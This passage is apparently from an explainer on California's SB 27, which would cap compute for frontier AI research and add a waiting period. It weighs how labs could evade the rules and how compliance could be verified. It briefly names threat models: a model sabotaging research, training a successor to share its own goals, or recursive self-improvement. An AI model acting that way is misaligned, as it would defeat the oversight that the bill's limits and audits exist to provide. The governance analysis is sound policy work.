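The cap is also a percentage, so the lab can do more research as it buys more chips. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, it will have 600,000 H100-equivalents for research again in about three and a half months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. In that model, a fixed percentage cap would put the lab a few months behind but wouldn't slow the long-run growth of its time horizons unless regulators kept lowering the percentage. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which rules out runaway progress from AI labour alone, so it may overstate what a cap can do.

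A much tighter cap would cause a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a lab that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Arithmetic gives a similar answer, since a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would take just over a year to make up for a cut from 64% to 15%. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

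A percentage cap also gives labs a reason to expand. The lab in the example could keep all 600,000 of its research chips if it grew to 1.5 million in total and used the other 900,000 for customers. A lab with few customers couldn't use extra chips this way, so the cap would restrict it most. According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about limits set as a fraction of compute. A limit on the absolute amount would remove this incentive, but would become stricter every year for a growing lab.

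### The waiting period

SB 27's waiting period would start when a developer last changed a model's parameters, so further training would restart it. During the wait, the developer could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer couldn't use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to significantly improve the developer's designs or training methods.

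The bill doesn't give a length, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested perhaps nine months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest model a lab could use for research would then have a time horizon less than a fifth of its best model's.

A delay would have little effect while people still do most of the research. Once AI does most of it, each improvement would take at least nine months to feed back into further research, which would prevent the fast feedback loop that people fear. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining the delay with a cap on research compute, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay helps more later. If they had to choose one, they would slightly prefer the cap.

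The delay also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals, and it gives outsiders time to examine the model before it starts doing research. A review like METR's, which took 113 days to appear, would fit within a nine-month delay but not a three-month one.

### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could, "quite optimistically", provide an extra year or so, but they list several ways labs could avoid its limits.

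Their main concern is that neither limit covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They argue that algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model below this line could beat the older, larger models a lab is allowed to use. This is plausible for efficient labs but not for every lab. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, a six-month delay would let a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP match an older one trained with about 3 × 10^25, but not one trained with 10^26. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models took considerably less than 10^26, so the gap could be small enough for Anthropic to use this exemption.

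The same exemption affects which developers the law covers. Only spending on research into models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a lab might escape the cap by moving enough of its research to smaller models. Lifland and colleagues suggest removing the exemption, which would deal with both problems.

Developers could also choose how to measure their compute. The bill counts operations, but chips do fewer operations per second when generating text than when training. Suppose the lab in the example uses its 600,000 research chips for training at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, while the other 400,000 serve customers at 10^14. Research takes 86% of the lab's compute if it counts the operations its chips actually perform, but 60% if it counts what they could do at peak speed. A lab would pick the lower figure. A lab with several kinds of chips could also give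 its researchers the kinds that its chosen method undercounts.

Nobody independent would have to check these numbers until 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. At the current pace, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months.

Research could also move to other companies. A start-up below the spending threshold could use a large lab's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and its work wouldn't count towards the lab's cap. The main worry is that the lab would then get the results, for example through a contract giving it rights to the start-up's discoveries. That would defeat much of the law's purpose, so the law would need to count research that others do on a lab's behalf.

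The fines could be too low to deter violations. A fine of $1 million a day is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute each day in the third quarter of 2026. Deterrence would therefore depend mostly on the fine set as a percentage of revenue, and the bill leaves that percentage blank.

Even a version of the law without these gaps could come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, only a month after the limits would begin in April. California's legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January, so lawmakers would have to move very quickly to meet even the April date.

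### Arguments against slowing research

Some critics doubt that governments should slow AI at all. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that delay could slow economic growth, scientific discovery and the development of new cures. It proposes that governments first decide which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. They would encourage a lab to shift resources to other work, such as new applications of AI, only if it passed that level. This would avoid much of the harm from delay if the danger never appeared. But a regulator would have to recognise the danger quickly, and Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

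Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. Leicht is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has agreed what this means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. SB 27 addresses part of that complaint, although whether it slows a lab noticeably would depend on the numbers it leaves blank.

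Slowing research now could also cause a jump in progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this would happen only if the restriction ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and if progress could then largely catch up. SB 27 makes a sudden jump fairly easy because the restricted chips would stay in use. If a lab had cut its research share from 60% to 15% and the law then lapsed, it could quadruple its research compute as fast as it could reassign chips from serving customers. But it couldn't instantly recover the results of a year of missed experiments, so it would probably catch up only partly. Raising the cap gradually would reduce the jump further.

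The most common objection is that American labs could lose their lead over China if they were delayed by a year, because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that as AI improves, this compute will increasingly provide both speed and labour, because it can run more AI researchers and experiments.

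But a research cap reduces this advantage. Suppose the nine-to-one ratio applied to the two countries' labs and both spent 60% of their compute on research. If American labs were held to 40%, they would still have six times as much research compute as Chinese labs. Under a 15% cap, they would have only 2.25 times as much. If Chinese labs also raised their research share to 90%, as some small ones do, the ratio would fall to 1.5. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its compute when American companies can't, and whether export controls could fail.

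*How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably true while Chinese labs are behind, but a slowdown wouldn't stop them from overtaking American labs through their own research. Given these arguments, it seems that the United States could adopt a mild cap on its own at an acceptable risk, but that a very strict one would be much riskier without an agreement with China.

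People also disagree about when to use whatever delay is available. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause doesn't give people the most time at the critical stage of AI's development. He would instead adjust limits on research compute as the danger changes, and tax the use of models that reach certain capabilities. SB 27 allows limits to change, but that gives a state emergency office a lot of influence over how fast the industry moves.

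### Amodei's speed limit and a treaty

Anthropic's chief executive also wants the law to limit the pace of AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risk
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the labs
- "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement"
- control over the pace of frontier development

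Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

A law could limit how fast models improve, or limit inputs such as compute. The first approach targets the danger more directly, but regulators would need tests that labs couldn't game, and the results would come only after training. A compute limit is easier to follow but affects the pace only indirectly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would combine the two by measuring progress with an index such as Epoch's, ideally including some private tests, and using the results to adjust how labs must divide their compute. In their example, labs must use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety. They must also publish all code and outputs from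 the safety work, with few exceptions, so that they can't use it to hide capabilities research. That would leave at most 5% for other research, or 50,000 of the example lab's million H100-equivalents.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) objects that Amodei seems to expect a domestic slowdown to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American labs resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China.

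*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, using FLOP thresholds. Members would track AI chips and check what the chips were running. Unlike SB 27, which would let a growing lab train ever larger models, the agreement would hold every run below a fixed size.

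Because better methods would make a fixed size limit less effective every year, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Enforcing that ban would be much harder than counting chips, especially if researchers can make progress with small experiments. The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

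### How could anyone check?

All these limits, even the ones that don't mention compute, depend on knowing what chips are used for. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab could break a waiting period by running the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. The amount is easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips and check the count against electricity use and cloud companies' records. A lab's total is uncertain mainly if it has chips at an undeclared site or has another company do its computing.

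Measuring how a lab allocates its compute requires the lab's own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each lab log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, and links to any agents the job launched. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

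The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. That rule closes a loophole, but it could discourage useful safety research by making it compete for limited compute.

Under the proposal, each report would also describe about 30 projects not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 5% of the compute for projects classed this way were going to disguised capabilities research, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one disguised project. If only 1% were, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the disguised project from its description.

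Customer privacy leaves another gap, because some customers have agreements under which the lab doesn't keep their text. The log wouldn't show what they asked the model to do, so a lab could hide research in such an account or have a friendly company hide it.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the lab in the example could hide 60,000 H100-equivalents. That is much less than the 200,000 that a 40% cap would move, so the cap would still slow the lab. But that much hidden compute would be a serious problem for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, because it could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

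The chips themselves might eventually provide better evidence. Keep the Future Human, a website that argues for limits on advanced AI, describes chips that could do only a certain amount of training or inference before needing new permission. Other designs would restrict how fast a model ran, or produce cryptographic proof of how a developer had trained it. Such chips could help countries verify an agreement even if they don't trust each other. But labs already have millions of ordinary chips, which would need changes or separate inspections. A law that takes effect in April 2027 would have to rely on logs, cloud records and people inside the labs.
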